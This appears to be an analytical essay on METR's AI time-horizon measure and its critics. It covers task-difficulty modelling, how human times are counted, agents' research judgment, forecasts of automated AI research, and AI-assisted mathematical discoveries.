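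The statistical model also has limits. It pulls each task's difficulty estimate toward the typical value for tasks of that length, most strongly when the results provide little information, as when every system fails the task. And it assigns each task a single difficulty for all systems. If one system reliably finds a trick that the others miss, the model treats this as extra agreement between repeated runs rather than as part of the task's difficulty.

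A large residual is still a useful sign that something other than length made a task hard. Nguyen and Fithian suggest comparing the estimated difficulties with descriptions of the tasks other than human time. Expert ratings of creativity and the results of hint tests would be obvious choices. If tasks with high creativity ratings also had large residuals, after allowing for missing knowledge and unclear instructions, insight would be a much better explanation.

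### An ability scale marked in hours

Nguyen and Fithian also plotted each system's ability, α, without converting it into hours. After they stretched and shifted the ability scale to fit METR's horizons, the abilities matched the horizons almost exactly, with an R² of 0.996 (1 would be a perfect match). The horizons from their own curve matched METR's less closely.

The algebra explains how this can happen. With a straight line and a shared slope, the logarithm of a system's horizon is:

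log h = α / β

With a curve, it is the length at which f reaches that value:

log h = f⁻¹(α / β)

Leaving out the conversion f⁻¹ gives the same expression as the straight line. The two models could still have given different values for a system's ability, α, but the values were nearly the same because the straight line was close enough to the curve. A system's ability depends on its results on every task, and most of the suite lies outside the flat stretch.

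METR's chart is therefore a good record of which systems are more capable on its tasks, and of how capability has grown, even if the hours on its axis are partly wrong. But a statement such as "this agent can do 12-hour tasks" depends on human time being an accurate measure of difficulty.

### Estimating human time from AI results

Liu, Gala and colleagues (2026), in *BRIDGE*, worked in the other direction and estimated how long people would need from how AI systems performed. Their item response model adds one number per task to the Rasch model:

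chance of success = σ(aᵢ × (θⱼ − bᵢ))

Here θⱼ is the ability of model j, bᵢ is the task's difficulty, and the discrimination aᵢ is how sharply the task separates strong models from weak ones. On METR's original tasks, difficulty rose linearly with the logarithm of human completion time, with an R² of 0.81. Each extra unit of difficulty corresponded to about 2.26 times as much human time.

Liu and colleagues used this line to estimate human times for other benchmarks. On Cybench, a set of puzzles from security contests, 92.3% of the estimates were between half and twice the time the first successful solver took. The correlation was weaker than on METR's tasks, with an R² of 0.45. The test left out puzzles that no model solved. On SWE-bench Verified, the estimates followed the order of the annotators' time categories and agreed with them better than direct guesses by GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro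 did.

This result conflicts less with Nguyen and Fithian's than it seems to. Liu and colleagues fitted only a straight line, and a curve with one flat stretch can still be nearly straight over the whole range. The tasks range from one second to 18 hours, which is 16 doublings in length. Suppose tasks are spread evenly over those doublings, time explains 81% of the variation in difficulty, and the scatter around the line is the same at every length. Time would then explain about 21% of the variation among tasks of one to sixteen hours, which cover four doublings, so it would be a poor guide to which of two long tasks an agent will fail.

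*BRIDGE* also found that horizons double about every six months, close to METR's figure. This result is only partly independent of METR's, because the human times used to fit the line and some of the AI results come from METR's tasks, though Liu and colleagues call it independent validation.

The method can make a task that needs insight look like one that needs long work. If a 30-minute task has a trick that makes it three units harder for AI than other 30-minute tasks, *BRIDGE* would estimate its length as 30 × 2.26³ minutes, or about five hours and 46 minutes. The estimate is a fair summary of how hard the task is for AI, but it overstates the time a human needs by about five hours.

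### Where length is a poor guide

In its 2025 comparison of domains, METR checked whether longer tasks were harder in other fields. It left a benchmark out of the main analysis if, for most models, doubling a task's length raised the odds of failure by less than 28%. Video-MME, which asks questions about videos, failed this check. Gemini 1.5 Pro answered 81.7% of questions correctly on videos under two minutes and 67.4% on videos of 30 to 60 minutes. At that rate of decline, the model's score would not fall to 50% until the videos were more than 1,000 minutes long.

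Irrelevant footage does not explain this. Another benchmark, CG-Bench, marks the parts of each video that a viewer needs to answer each question. When METR ran GPT-4o-mini on the benchmark's 3,000 questions, the success rate fell by less than one percentage point for each doubling of the relevant footage, and the data were consistent with no fall. METR suspects that the number of steps needed to answer a question does not grow with video length. To learn the color of a thief's coat, for example, a viewer has to find one scene, whether the film lasts ten minutes or two hours.

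But people can skip through a video, so its length is not human completion time. The same caution applies to SWE-Lancer, a benchmark of freelance programming jobs, because METR used each job's price in place of hours. OpenAI's o1 did not do significantly worse on expensive jobs than on cheap ones, and in January 2026 METR still had no explanation for this. These two results show that convenient substitutes for human time can fail to predict AI performance, but they don't show that measured human time fails to predict it.

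Contest programming gave the opposite result. For LiveCodeBench, METR assumed that easy problems take 8 minutes and hard ones 40, based on one researcher's practice times. Models' success rates fell more steeply from easy to hard than this fivefold difference would predict. On METR's software tasks, a drop that steep would correspond to about a 40-fold difference in length. METR suspects that the hard problems are harder in ways other than length. The need for insight is a plausible reason, given how badly models did on the observation-heavy problems in LiveCodeBench Pro, but the practice times are too rough to show how much of the gap it explains.

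*OSWorld 2.0* includes estimates of how long its tasks take people, and it shows a large gap between people and agents. The median task takes a person about 1.6 hours. METR's curve for Claude Opus 4.6 implies a success rate of about three quarters on software tasks of that length, but the newer Opus 4.8 completed only 20.6% of the OSWorld 2.0 tasks. Length still mattered, since success fell toward zero on the longest tasks, but agents also often failed tasks that people find easy.

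The partial scores suggest that these failures were related. The benchmark checks the final result of each task at about 27 points on average. If an agent passed each check independently with the same probability, it would need to pass 94% of them to complete 20.6% of its tasks. Opus 4.8's average partial score was only 54.8%, so its failed checks must have come in clusters. For example, an agent that overlooks an email changing the terms of an expense claim can get everything that depends on those terms wrong. Agents also spent less than 7% of their effort finding and repairing their own errors.

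The evidence from ordinary jobs is even less favorable. *Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides* (Mertens et al., 2026) found that human time poorly predicted AI success across a broad range of economically relevant tasks, according to Nguyen and Fithian. The study used thousands of evaluations by workers, whereas METR's tasks are mostly software problems that a program can grade. Nguyen and Fithian add that tasks may still have a consistent order of difficulty when human time doesn't predict it.

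Work inside AI companies also seems harder than its length suggests. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compared METR-style horizons at 80% success with OpenAI's and Google's figures for their own internal tasks. The METR-style horizons were 33 times as long as OpenAI's and 41 times as long as Google's. Naam derived the METR-style horizons from an index that combines many benchmarks, not from direct runs on METR's tasks, so some of the gap may come from the conversion.

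### Timing only the people who succeed

METR times only successful attempts. If one person in ten saw the trick and finished a task in 30 minutes, while the other nine gave up after eight hours, METR would record the task as 30 minutes long.

Another approach is to ask how much human time it takes, on average, to get one success. If a share p of people succeed, and people try the task one after another until someone does, the answer is:

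expected time = time of a success + ((1 − p) / p) × time of a failure

With these numbers, the expected time to complete the task, including failed attempts, is 0.5 + 9 × 8 = 72.5 hours. A simpler correction assumes that failures take as long as successes and divides the successful time by the success rate, which gives 0.5 / 0.1 = 5 hours. The task's length is therefore 0.5, 5 or 72.5 hours, depending on the rule.

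METR has used more than one of these rules. In the 2025 comparison of domains, it adjusted human times for success rates on the original *OSWorld* and on two sets of mathematics problems, including practice AIME exams. It assumed that the longest AIME question takes five times as long as the shortest, and that a strong student has a 98% chance of solving question 1 and a 10% chance of solving question 15. Dividing the times by those chances makes question 15 count as 49 times as long as question 1. Needing a rare idea therefore made a problem count as longer on AIME, but not on METR's own tasks. METR acknowledged that this difference may make horizons on its own tasks look short by comparison.

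The rule matters most for agents that are good at finding ideas. An agent that finds the trick gets credit for only a 30-minute task, although nine of the ten people could not do it in a day. METR's horizon might therefore hardly move even if agents became much better at such tasks. If an agent misses the trick, it seems to have failed a short, easy task.

Kwa and colleagues excluded failed human attempts when they calculated the lengths of the longer tasks in the original study, which left out almost half of the attempts. Only 286 of 558 attempts at those tasks succeeded, compared with 236 of 249 at the single-step tasks.

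Whether 30 minutes is a reasonable length for the task depends on why the other nine people failed. If they lacked knowledge that any suitable expert has, it is reasonable. If they were as qualified as the tenth person and did not think of the trick, their failures are the best evidence that the task depends on a rare idea. METR attributes many of the failures to boredom and its pay scheme. It could check by giving people the key idea after they fail and counting how many then finish.

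METR has said that survival analysis would lengthen its estimates of how long tasks take. Medical researchers use this method for patients who are still alive when a study ends. Here, it would treat a failed eight-hour attempt as evidence that the task takes more than eight hours. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026), a reanalysis published on November 29, counted failed attempts and found time horizons 28% to 47% longer. That equals about two and a half to four months of progress at the original study's doubling time. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis.

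The 47% increase is much smaller than the jump from half an hour to 72.5 hours in the example, but it applies to whole horizons, and a few insight-bound tasks could have lengths that are wrong by a factor of 100 without changing a horizon much. ErnestScribbler also describes a possible bias that can't be confirmed or ruled out from the public data. If METR gave harder tasks to stronger people, the recorded times would understate how much harder those tasks are, and correcting for this could change the doubling time.

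*Is METR Underestimating LLM Time Horizons?* uses the human failures more directly by defining an alternative horizon as the longest task length at which an AI system is still more reliable than METR's human participants. This horizon doubled every 1.9 months, compared with every 6.8 months for the ordinary one over the same period.

Much of the difference could come from the geometry. People's success rates also fall as tasks get longer, and the new horizon is the point where the human curve and the AI curve cross. If both are logistic curves with constant slopes, the crossing point moves faster than the ordinary horizon by this factor:

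AI slope / (AI slope − human slope)

If the human slope were 72% of the AI slope, the factor would be about 3.6, which would reduce 6.8 months to 1.9. When the slopes are this similar, a small error in either one shifts the crossing point a lot. The measure also assumes that people tried their best, which METR doubts.

### Fourteen tasks between one hour and four

In December 2025, the blogger shash42 pointed out in *How to game the METR plot* that METR's suite had only 14 tasks that took people between one and four hours, the range that mattered most for the newest systems that year. The topics of those tasks were public, so a company could raise its model's time horizon by training on similar problems, even unintentionally. One commenter replied that the evidence for exponential growth comes from six years of results and similar trends in other data, not from these few tasks.

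A few tasks can greatly affect a model's measured time horizon. When METR recalculated horizons without the public tasks, the 50% horizon changed by 5% to 10% for most models, but for Opus 4.6 it fell from 11 hours and 59 minutes to 7 hours and 11 minutes. Opus 4.6 had done extremely well on the RE-Bench tasks, all of which are public, and succeeded in every run of one that Opus 4.5 had always failed. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on the public tasks, and METR considers the scores legitimate. In RE-Bench tasks, an agent tries to improve a measurable result, and Opus 4.6 seems to be particularly good at that kind of work.

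The confidence intervals for time horizons are wide. Opus 4.6's 95% interval ran from 5.3 to 66 hours, according to *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026). Cotra, who works at METR, also notes that there are few tasks at the longest lengths, and that those lengths are more often guessed than measured. Guessing adds bias as well as noise, because the tasks that appear longest tend to be the ones whose lengths METR overestimated. METR's attempt to correct for this lowered Opus 4.6's horizon by 25% to 40% in most versions. Counting failed human attempts raises the horizon, so the two corrections could largely cancel out.

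METR's main reply is that the growth rate matters more than any single horizon. If every recorded time were half the true time, every horizon would be half its true length, but the doubling time would stay the same. METR argued in its January note that even errors that grow with task length would have little effect on the doubling time, because the longest tasks are about 10,000 times as long as the shortest. METR also reported a colleague's warning that it could be misjudging how much progress sped up in 2025, because most of the longer tasks lack human timings.

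The measured growth rate can depend on which human times are used. When Kwa and colleagues used the time estimates from SWE-bench Verified, the horizon doubled about every 70 days, compared with 143 days on their own tasks for models from 2024. They suspect that the SWE-bench estimates, which are meant for engineers who know the code, understate the time for easier tasks the most. That would stretch the time scale and make progress look faster.

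Critics also doubt that other benchmarks can confirm the trend. Nathan Witkin, who wrote *Against the METR Graph* (2026), argued in Transformer that the benchmarks in METR's comparison of domains share the weaknesses of METR's graph. He said that many use guesses for human times and have unrealistic tasks, and that AI companies train heavily for all of them. If he is right, agreement between the benchmarks is weaker evidence for the trend, because the same errors could affect them all.

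Longer tasks would reduce the uncertainty, but METR's suite had none over 30 hours in March. In November, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) wrote in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the abilities most relevant to AI research were also becoming harder to measure. The straight line may not hold for longer tasks either. Nguyen and Fithian warn that difficulty could level off again beyond 30 hours or rise much more steeply.

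## What longer time horizons say about ideas and judgment

Even if the straight line held for tasks of a month or a year, it would describe only tasks like METR's, which have clear instructions and results that a program can score. Researchers often work without either, and better timing data would not show whether growth on tasks like METR's carries over to that kind of work.

### Shannon's five years and Amundsen's three

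Scholl (2025), in *The “Length” of “Horizons”*, objects to using time as a unit of difficulty at all. Claude Shannon took about five years to discover information theory, and Roald Amundsen took about three to get through the Northwest Passage. Scholl doubts that Amundsen's achievement was three fifths as hard in any meaningful sense. Shoveling a canal across Mexico and persuading a head of state to end a war are difficult in different ways, and it is not obvious how to compare them in hours. Scholl also does not see how a time horizon would describe what made Isaac Newton unusually productive.

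Scholl also objects to the tasks, writing that none of the 170 in METR's original suite requires a novel thought. This is true if the thought has to be new to the world, but doubtful if it only has to be new to the solver, since some of the tasks involve guessing a hidden function. But whoever writes such a task already knows what will count as success, and Scholl argues that this biases all benchmarks. If people know the criterion for success in advance, the solution is usually close to what they already know. An AI company can also train a model against the criterion until it does well. Benchmarks would then overrepresent the problems that AI systems are best at.

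Scholl allows for exceptions, such as famous open problems in mathematics. AI systems have since solved some of these, so a problem can have an exact criterion for success and still need an idea that nobody has had.

Some readers replied that people are the wrong comparison, because time horizons could distinguish between AI systems even if they don't distinguish Newton from anyone else. Similarly, working memory explains much of the difference in ability between people, but it might explain almost nothing among aliens who all had enormous working memories.

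Another reply is that the trend is an empirical regularity and needs no theory. Developers rely on scaling laws, which describe how a language model's errors in predicting text fall as the model grows, although nobody has derived from first principles why lower error should improve so many other abilities. Scholl answers that more evidence supports scaling laws than horizon trends, and that it is unclear what even scaling laws imply about when a particular ability will arrive.

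METR found similar exponential growth in domains outside software, but it expects horizons across all economically valuable work to differ by several orders of magnitude. One commenter took this as modest evidence that growth rates carry over from one domain to another, and as almost no evidence about the level of any particular ability. Forecasts depend on both the level and the growth rate. A hundredfold gap between two horizons is 6.6 doublings, so the weaker domain would reach the stronger domain's present level in a little over two years if its horizons doubled every four months, or in nearly four years if they doubled every seven months. None of the domains METR compared was original research, so forecasters have to guess both the gap and the growth rate for research.

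### Months of programming, a week of research

Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* describes some very large projects that Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, had agents attempt in early 2026. Greenblatt focused on software tasks that are easy and cheap to check and need few new ideas. On these tasks, Greenblatt estimated that the public models of March 2026 had a 50% horizon of between a month and several years, about 20 times as long as on METR's suite. Greenblatt had expected a factor of four, and considered well over 100 plausible. Twenty times Opus 4.6's 12-hour horizon is 240 hours, or six weeks of full-time work. The estimate is an informed guess based on a few projects, and Greenblatt thought the 90% horizon on such tasks was much shorter.

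This is because an agent can write tests for its own program, run them, fix whatever fails and repeat. A bad decision then rarely ruins the project, because the tests reveal it. In the 96-step database job, for example, an agent with a 50% chance of finishing makes a mistake in 0.72% of steps. If tests allow it to find and repair 19 of every 20 mistakes, only 0.036% of steps end in a lasting error. Its horizon, the length of job it can finish half the time, grows from 96 steps to about 1,930, or from eight hours to 160, although the agent has no better ideas and is no more careful.

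Easy checking also helps during training, since a company can automatically reward a model for passing tests. To separate the two benefits, Greenblatt considers tasks that a company can check for training but that an agent can't easily check while working. Greenblatt thinks agents do far worse on these than on tasks they can check themselves, and only somewhat worse still on tasks that are hard for anyone to check. If that is right, checking and retrying during a task helps agents more than training on automatically marked tasks does.

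Two of the projects were software that would take people three to 30 years of work. After one or two hours of written guidance from Greenblatt, the agents produced what looked like three to 12 months of useful work on them. The code was low quality, and Greenblatt had to remind the agents to keep going and to tidy up.

A third task was to improve something in AI research that people had already optimized well. Checking the result again took little effort and few resources, but the agents made only as much progress as a strong professional would make in a few days to a little over a week. They were not good at finding ideas or choosing which to investigate, and they spent most of their time on small adjustments. This comparison comes close to varying the need for ideas while keeping checking easy, and useful work fell from months to about a week. But it includes only one research task, and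 some of the progress was lost because the agents spent a lot of time waiting for experiments to finish.

One possible objection is that the software projects are long mainly because a manager could split them up and delegate the parts. A replacement for an existing program needs many features, and different programmers could write them. Suppose a project has 30 parts that each take a person a day, and an agent succeeds at each part half the time. With one attempt per part, its chance of completing the project is about one in a billion. If tests show which parts have failed and the agent can try each one up to seven times, its chance is 79%. The agent can now complete a six-week project, although its horizon on any single part is still one day. (This assumes independent attempts. Real attempts tend to fail on the same tasks, which would reduce the gain.)

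METR does not count a task as long if people can trivially split it. Most large programs are not quite that easy to split, because their parts have to work together. Greenblatt accepts that a lot of software consists of many separate jobs, but says that some software, such as systems that run several processes at once, is much harder to build piece by piece. Either way, the extra length comes from labor and retries, so the factor of 20 is not evidence that agents are having better ideas.

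Greenblatt doubts that much of today's AI research falls into the easy category. Writing a fast version of a precisely specified model design does, but most research needs expensive experiments or good judgment about what to try and how to interpret the results. If a share s of the work becomes a times as fast and the rest stays the same, the whole speeds up by this factor:

speedup = 1 / ((1 − s) + s / a)

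If 60% of the work goes ten times as fast, research as a whole goes 2.2 times as fast. Even infinitely fast agents would raise that only to 2.5 times. Greenblatt expects a moderate speedup of this kind, but he also thinks a lot of progress comes from fairly unexciting research, so very fast engineers with mediocre judgment could still make a large difference.

### The November 2026 update

According to METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026), even the expanded suite it released in January was nearly saturated. The November update by Kinniment and colleagues therefore added tasks that take people far longer and open-ended tasks that a program cannot grade.

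Faisal (2026), in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*, reports that recent models such as GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that this time horizon doubles roughly every 3.6 months, or grows tenfold per year. *METR Time Horizons*, a post about the January suite, gave the same yearly rate but predicted that growth would slow in 2026 or 2027, once companies were using a sizable share of their computing power for reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards for success. The November figures show no slowdown. At this pace, the horizon would reach a working month around the middle of 2027, two years ahead of the central estimate in the original study. However, the human times in the new suite are mostly estimates, and ErnestScribbler found that errors in such times affect the horizons much more than they affect the doubling time.

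For one of the open-ended tasks, models designed evaluations for METR to use in its research, and METR's staff graded the designs. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarizes reporting by MIT Technology Review, says that the staff considered none of the designs useful. Yet Opus 5.5 was graded "borderline above the bar," while models a year earlier had been "clearly below the bar." A design must therefore be able to reach the bar without being good enough to use. The grades suggest improvement, but they can't be used to calculate a doubling time because nobody knows how far apart they are.

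The models also scored philosophical arguments, and did worse than people. This task helps separate judgment from ideation, because the model only has to rate an argument that someone else supplied. Designing an evaluation takes both, since the designer has to think of a task and then foresee whether its results will mean anything. Judgment is hard to test this way because the standard usually comes from other people's opinions, so a model can lose points for an unusual view as well as for a poor one. The update also includes few judgment tasks, and METR's Matt Putz expects that trends on such tasks will remain hard to establish.

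METR had seen weak judgment in individual models earlier in the year. In June, METR (2026) tested Claude Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks, and the model solved some that every public model METR had tested had failed. On a separate open-ended research task, it made poor choices about which measures of success to focus on and which information to prioritize. Choosing badly among available options is a failure of judgment more than of ideation.

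METR (2026) tested the next version, Mythos 5.1, on an open-ended research task called Sunlight and a restricted form of the NanoGPT Speedrun, a contest to train a small language model as quickly as possible. The speedrun is easy to score, but clever ideas and careful tuning can both improve the result. In November, METR (2026) concluded, largely from the speedrun result, that Mythos 5.2 was substantially better than Claude Fable 5.1 on verifiable tasks, but still thought it probably could not fully automate AI research and development.

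### What OpenAI's researchers hand over

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (November 2026) covers research tasks that staff gave to agents, none of them designed as a test. Of the tasks that would take a person two to four hours, agents needed no help with an estimated 46% in October, up from 23% in March. Results also depended heavily on the type of work. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports a 79% success rate for monitoring training runs and a 75% failure rate for writing inference code, the software that runs a finished model.

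On METR's curve, with a slope of 0.6, a drop from 79% to 25% corresponds to a task 16 times as long. Unless inference tasks take people much longer than monitoring does, something other than length explains most of the gap. But the gap doesn't match a simple division between labor and judgment. Monitoring a training run seems to require judgment, since someone has to notice an odd result and decide whether it matters, whereas inference code is engineering. Changes to inference code may be expensive to check, because a change that works in a small test can fail or slow down on the full system. Greenblatt similarly says that when optimizing large training runs, it takes expensive experiments to confirm that a change is correct and efficient.

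OpenAI also found that its models do worse on employees' tasks than on METR's original ones, which are easier to verify. Naam converted the company data into 80% horizons. Faisal gives these as about 16 minutes for OpenAI, after an adjustment, and nine minutes for Google. Naam argues the gap with METR's results is also widening, because OpenAI's internal horizon grew much more slowly between June and October than extrapolations from METR's chart would predict.

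The rise from 23% to 46% does not settle whether Naam is right about growth, because the estimated growth in the time horizon depends on which curve is assumed. With METR's logistic curve and a slope of 0.6, the 50% horizon on these tasks more than tripled in seven months, doubling about every four months, which is close to METR's own rate. Under the constant-hazard model, the horizon grew by a factor of only 1.9, doubling every seven and a half months.

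Researchers may also have handed over harder work as the agents improved, in which case the success rate understates the progress. Some tasks may also be impossible, which Naam lists among the criticisms. If nobody could complete 15% of them, an agent would have to complete 94% of the others to reach 80% overall, and the 80% horizon would look very short.

In its September post, also titled *Research acceleration* (2026), OpenAI announced that it had built an automated "research intern," a system that carries out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that take a skilled researcher a few days. People at OpenAI still do the work that most needs judgment, which is setting priorities and deciding which ideas and results to pursue. The 46% therefore describes how well agents do after a researcher has decided that a task is worth doing.

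### Rediscovering published findings

A benchmark can include more of the research process if the answer is already known. *FIRE-Bench* (Wang, Bai and colleagues, 2026) bases 30 core tasks on published studies of how language models behave. The agent receives a research question, the data to use and the criteria for evaluating results, but it has to design the experiment, run it and draw its own conclusions. One question is how a model's accuracy depends on the position of the relevant document in a long text. In the original study, accuracy was highest when the document was at the start or end and lowest when it was in the middle. To rediscover this, an agent has to think of moving the document around, then recognize the pattern in the results.

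A language model breaks the agent's conclusion and the published one into single claims and compares them. Precision is the share of the agent's claims that are correct, and recall is the share of the published claims that the agent found. The score combines them:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

If half of an agent's claims are correct and it finds 40% of the published ones, its score is 2 × 0.5 × 0.4 / 0.9, or 44%.

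The strongest agent scored below 50%, and scores varied widely between runs. Wang and colleagues sorted the failures by research stage and found that most came from planning and forming conclusions, rather than from writing code and running experiments. Labor was therefore not the main obstacle, at least on studies small enough to run within a day. The agents used models from 2025, such as GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4, so the scores are out of date. The same breakdown for newer agents would show whether planning has improved as fast as coding.

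A planning failure can mean that the agent never thought of the right experiment, or that it thought of it but chose a worse one. A wrong conclusion is more clearly a failure of judgment, because the agent already has its results. A low score could also come from a sound experiment that differs from the published one, but Wang and colleagues report that this was rare.

*FIRE-Bench* would be easy to turn into a hint test. For each task, Wang and colleagues withhold a full description of the original experiment from the agent, and they point out that supplying it would reduce the task to implementing a specified experiment. Comparing results with and without the description would show how much of the difficulty comes from designing the experiment. Neither version would test whether an agent can find a question worth asking, since the original researchers had already done that.

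### Separating ideas, judgment and checking

Most of these tests change several things at once. The table gives a rough classification of what each task requires.

| Task | New ideas needed | Judgment needed | Can the agent cheaply check its own work? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Greenblatt's software projects | Few | Some | Yes |
| Greenblatt's AI research task | Many | Some | Yes |
| Scoring philosophical arguments (METR) | None | Much | No |
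| Designing an evaluation (METR) | Many | Much | No |
| Rediscovering a finding (*FIRE-Bench*) | Some | Much | No |

Agents do better at a large software project than at evaluation design, but the two tasks differ in all three columns, so comparing them cannot show why. Results on philosophical arguments suggest that a lack of ideas is not the whole problem. Greenblatt's research task suggests that being easy to check is not enough for agents to do well on a task that needs good ideas. These tests have no common scale, so they cannot show which weakness limits agents more.

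Better comparisons would change one factor at a time. A researcher could isolate checking by giving agents the same software project with and without the ability to run the program. The researcher could isolate judgment by giving an agent twenty proposed experiments whose results are known but unpublished, and seeing which ones it chooses. An agent that chooses well from this list but produces a poor list of its own lacks ideas, while one that lists excellent experiments but runs the wrong ones lacks judgment.

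Growth rates may differ between the columns too. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* found that progress had sped up on three measures, concentrated in programming and mathematics. Answers in those fields are easy to check automatically, so companies can use reinforcement learning to train models on them. Epoch AI warns that progress may not have sped up as much on tasks that are harder to check.

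### Forecasts with and without research taste

The simplest forecasts extend the horizon trend. The AI Futures Project, the forecasting group behind the *AI 2027* scenario, has called METR's tasks "the best benchmark currently available for extrapolating to very capable AIs," according to Transformer's *Against the METR graph*. In January 2026, Cotra used the trend to predict a 50% horizon of about 24 hours by the end of the year, with a one-in-five chance of more than 40 hours. When Opus 4.6 reached about 12 hours in February, Cotra raised the prediction to over 100 hours. METR's November figure of about a working week is between the two predictions.

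Extending the trend to the automation of research requires also assuming that agents with long enough horizons will choose good experiments, an ability researchers call research taste. The AI Futures Project's forecasting model does not make this assumption. It uses time horizons to predict when AI systems will automate coding, and it has a separate parameter for research taste.

An invented example shows how much this can matter. Suppose that fully automating research requires both a horizon of 2,000 hours, about a working year, and the taste of the best human researchers. If the horizon doubles every 3.6 months, it grows from 40 hours to 2,000 in about 20 months. Suppose too that agents now have the taste of an average researcher, and that the best researchers are three standard deviations better. If agents' taste improves by two standard deviations a year, it matches the best researchers'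 in 18 months, slightly before the horizon reaches 2,000 hours, so the horizon determines the date of full automation. If it improves by half a standard deviation a year, it takes six years, and a forecast based on the horizon alone is more than four years too early. METR's grades for evaluation design are far too coarse to show which rate is closer to the truth.

Greenblatt thinks that taste is improving much more slowly than agents' general abilities. One explanation Greenblatt offers is that taste comes mostly from pretraining, the first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text. Progress in pretraining may be two to three times slower than AI progress overall. In early 2026, Greenblatt expected that agents would need at least several more years to match the taste of top human experts, but put the chance of fully automated AI research by the end of 2028 at a little under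 30%, about double the earlier estimate.

The AI Futures Project made a larger change in November. Its members forecast when a company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on a team of the world's best human researchers without AI. Daniel Kokotajlo, the most bullish of them, had given this a 50% chance of happening before 2029. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) reports that all of them expect it will probably happen in 2027 unless companies deliberately slow down.

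Lifland and colleagues changed their forecasts because of METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR estimated that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as before, though it would not have been surprised by anything from 1.3 to 3 times as fast. It guessed that AI was responsible for about 80% of the acceleration. From these estimates, Lifland and colleagues calculate that AI alone was speeding up progress by a factor of about 1.7.

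The estimate is some evidence against Scholl's doubts. Kwa and colleagues had expected substantial automation of AI research once horizons reached tens of hours, and horizons of about that length have now coincided with a large speedup. But agents could have produced the speedup without any research taste. By the formula above, making 41% of the work almost instantaneous would speed up the whole by a factor of 1.7, even if people still supplied every idea. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) emphasizes that METR observed no bottleneck that would stop further acceleration, but a shortage of good ideas might not show up until agents have taken over most of the other work.

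Outsiders can't check how much taste contributed, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. METR adds that much of it had several plausible interpretations, and that Anthropic's researchers are also uncertain about it.

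## Research results produced by AI

Outsiders can examine AI research much more closely in mathematics, because the results are public and anyone can check the proofs. In 2026, AI systems solved open problems that mathematicians had failed to solve for decades. Unlike olympiad problems, these were not guaranteed to have a short solution, or any solution. Three of the results differ in how much they depended on a rare idea and how much on a large amount of work.

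### A counterexample anyone can check

The Jacobian conjecture is about maps that turn one list of numbers into another of the same length, using only addition and multiplication. Each such map has a quantity from calculus called the Jacobian determinant. Wherever the determinant isn't zero, different inputs that are close enough together give different outputs. The conjecture was that if the determinant is the same nonzero number everywhere, no two inputs give the same output, however far apart they are.

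On July 20, 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced a counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture, a map in three variables. Its Jacobian determinant is −2 everywhere, but the inputs (0, 0, −1/4), (1, −3/2, 13/2) and (−1, 3/2, 13/2) all give the output (−1/4, 0, 0). A patient student can check this by hand. Ramos, Hulak and de Queiroz confirmed it with a proof-checking program the same day, in *Formal Verification of an Explicit Counterexample to the Jacobian Conjecture* (2026). They note that Alpöge credited Akhil Mathew with prompting the question and Anthropic's model Claude Fable with work that led to the map.

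The mathematician Terence Tao explains in *A digestion of the Jacobian conjecture counterexample* (2026), on the blog What's new, why brute force is highly unlikely to find such a counterexample. The map's three formulas go up to degree seven, so its Jacobian determinant could have about 1,300 nonconstant terms, all of which must cancel. Each formula has only 120 coefficients to adjust. Even if every coefficient had to be −1, 0 or 1, there would be about 10^172 maps to try.

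This rules out blind search, but a search guided by the right structure could be far smaller. Tao's post describes such a structure, which mathematicians worked out after the announcement. Multiplying a linear expression by a quadratic one gives a cubic. A typical cubic has three linear factors, and any of them could have been the original linear expression, so three different inputs give the same output. But a small change to the inputs moves each factor only slightly, so it is still clear which factor was the original linear expression, and nearby inputs never give the same output. The inputs have five coordinates, but the map needs three, so two extra conditions are used to remove two of them. For one choice of conditions, the remaining space is equivalent to ordinary three-dimensional space. Tao can verify this equivalence by calculation but has no completely satisfactory geometric explanation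 for it.

Finding the counterexample is therefore almost purely insight-bound for anyone who thinks of factoring cubics, because the rest takes only a page or two of algebra. Fable may have found it differently. People worked out this explanation afterward, so it does not show how many other maps the model tried first.

### Points one unit apart

The unit distance problem is to find the largest number of pairs among n points on a flat surface that can be exactly one unit apart. Paul Erdős showed in 1946 that a square grid gives slightly more than n pairs, and conjectured that no arrangement does much better, meaning that the largest number of pairs is n raised to a power that approaches 1 as n grows. In May 2026, an internal OpenAI model disproved the conjecture by constructing arrangements for which the power stays above 1 by a fixed amount.

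*Remarks on the Disproof of the Unit Distance Conjecture*, by nine mathematicians (Alon, Bloom and colleagues, 2026), traces where the proof's ideas came from and gives a simpler version a few pages long. Erdős's grid corresponds to a number field, a system of numbers made by adding the roots of an equation to the ordinary fractions. For the grid, the added root is the square root of −1. Mathematicians had usually kept the field fixed, but the model used an infinite sequence of larger and larger fields, which Alon and colleagues identify as a novel ingredient.

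The whole numbers of a large field form a lattice in a space with many dimensions. A counting argument shows that the lattice, once scaled, has a great many steps whose size is exactly 1 in every coordinate. The proof then takes a large block of lattice points and keeps only one coordinate of each, which is a point in the plane. Two lattice points separated by one of these steps become two points one unit apart in the plane, and as the fields grow, the number of such pairs grows faster than the number of points.

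Nobody could have found this result by arranging points and counting pairs. In the simplified version, the exponent exceeds 1 by only about 6 × 10^−38, so the guaranteed number of pairs does not reach twice the number of points until the number of points has about 5 × 10^36 digits.

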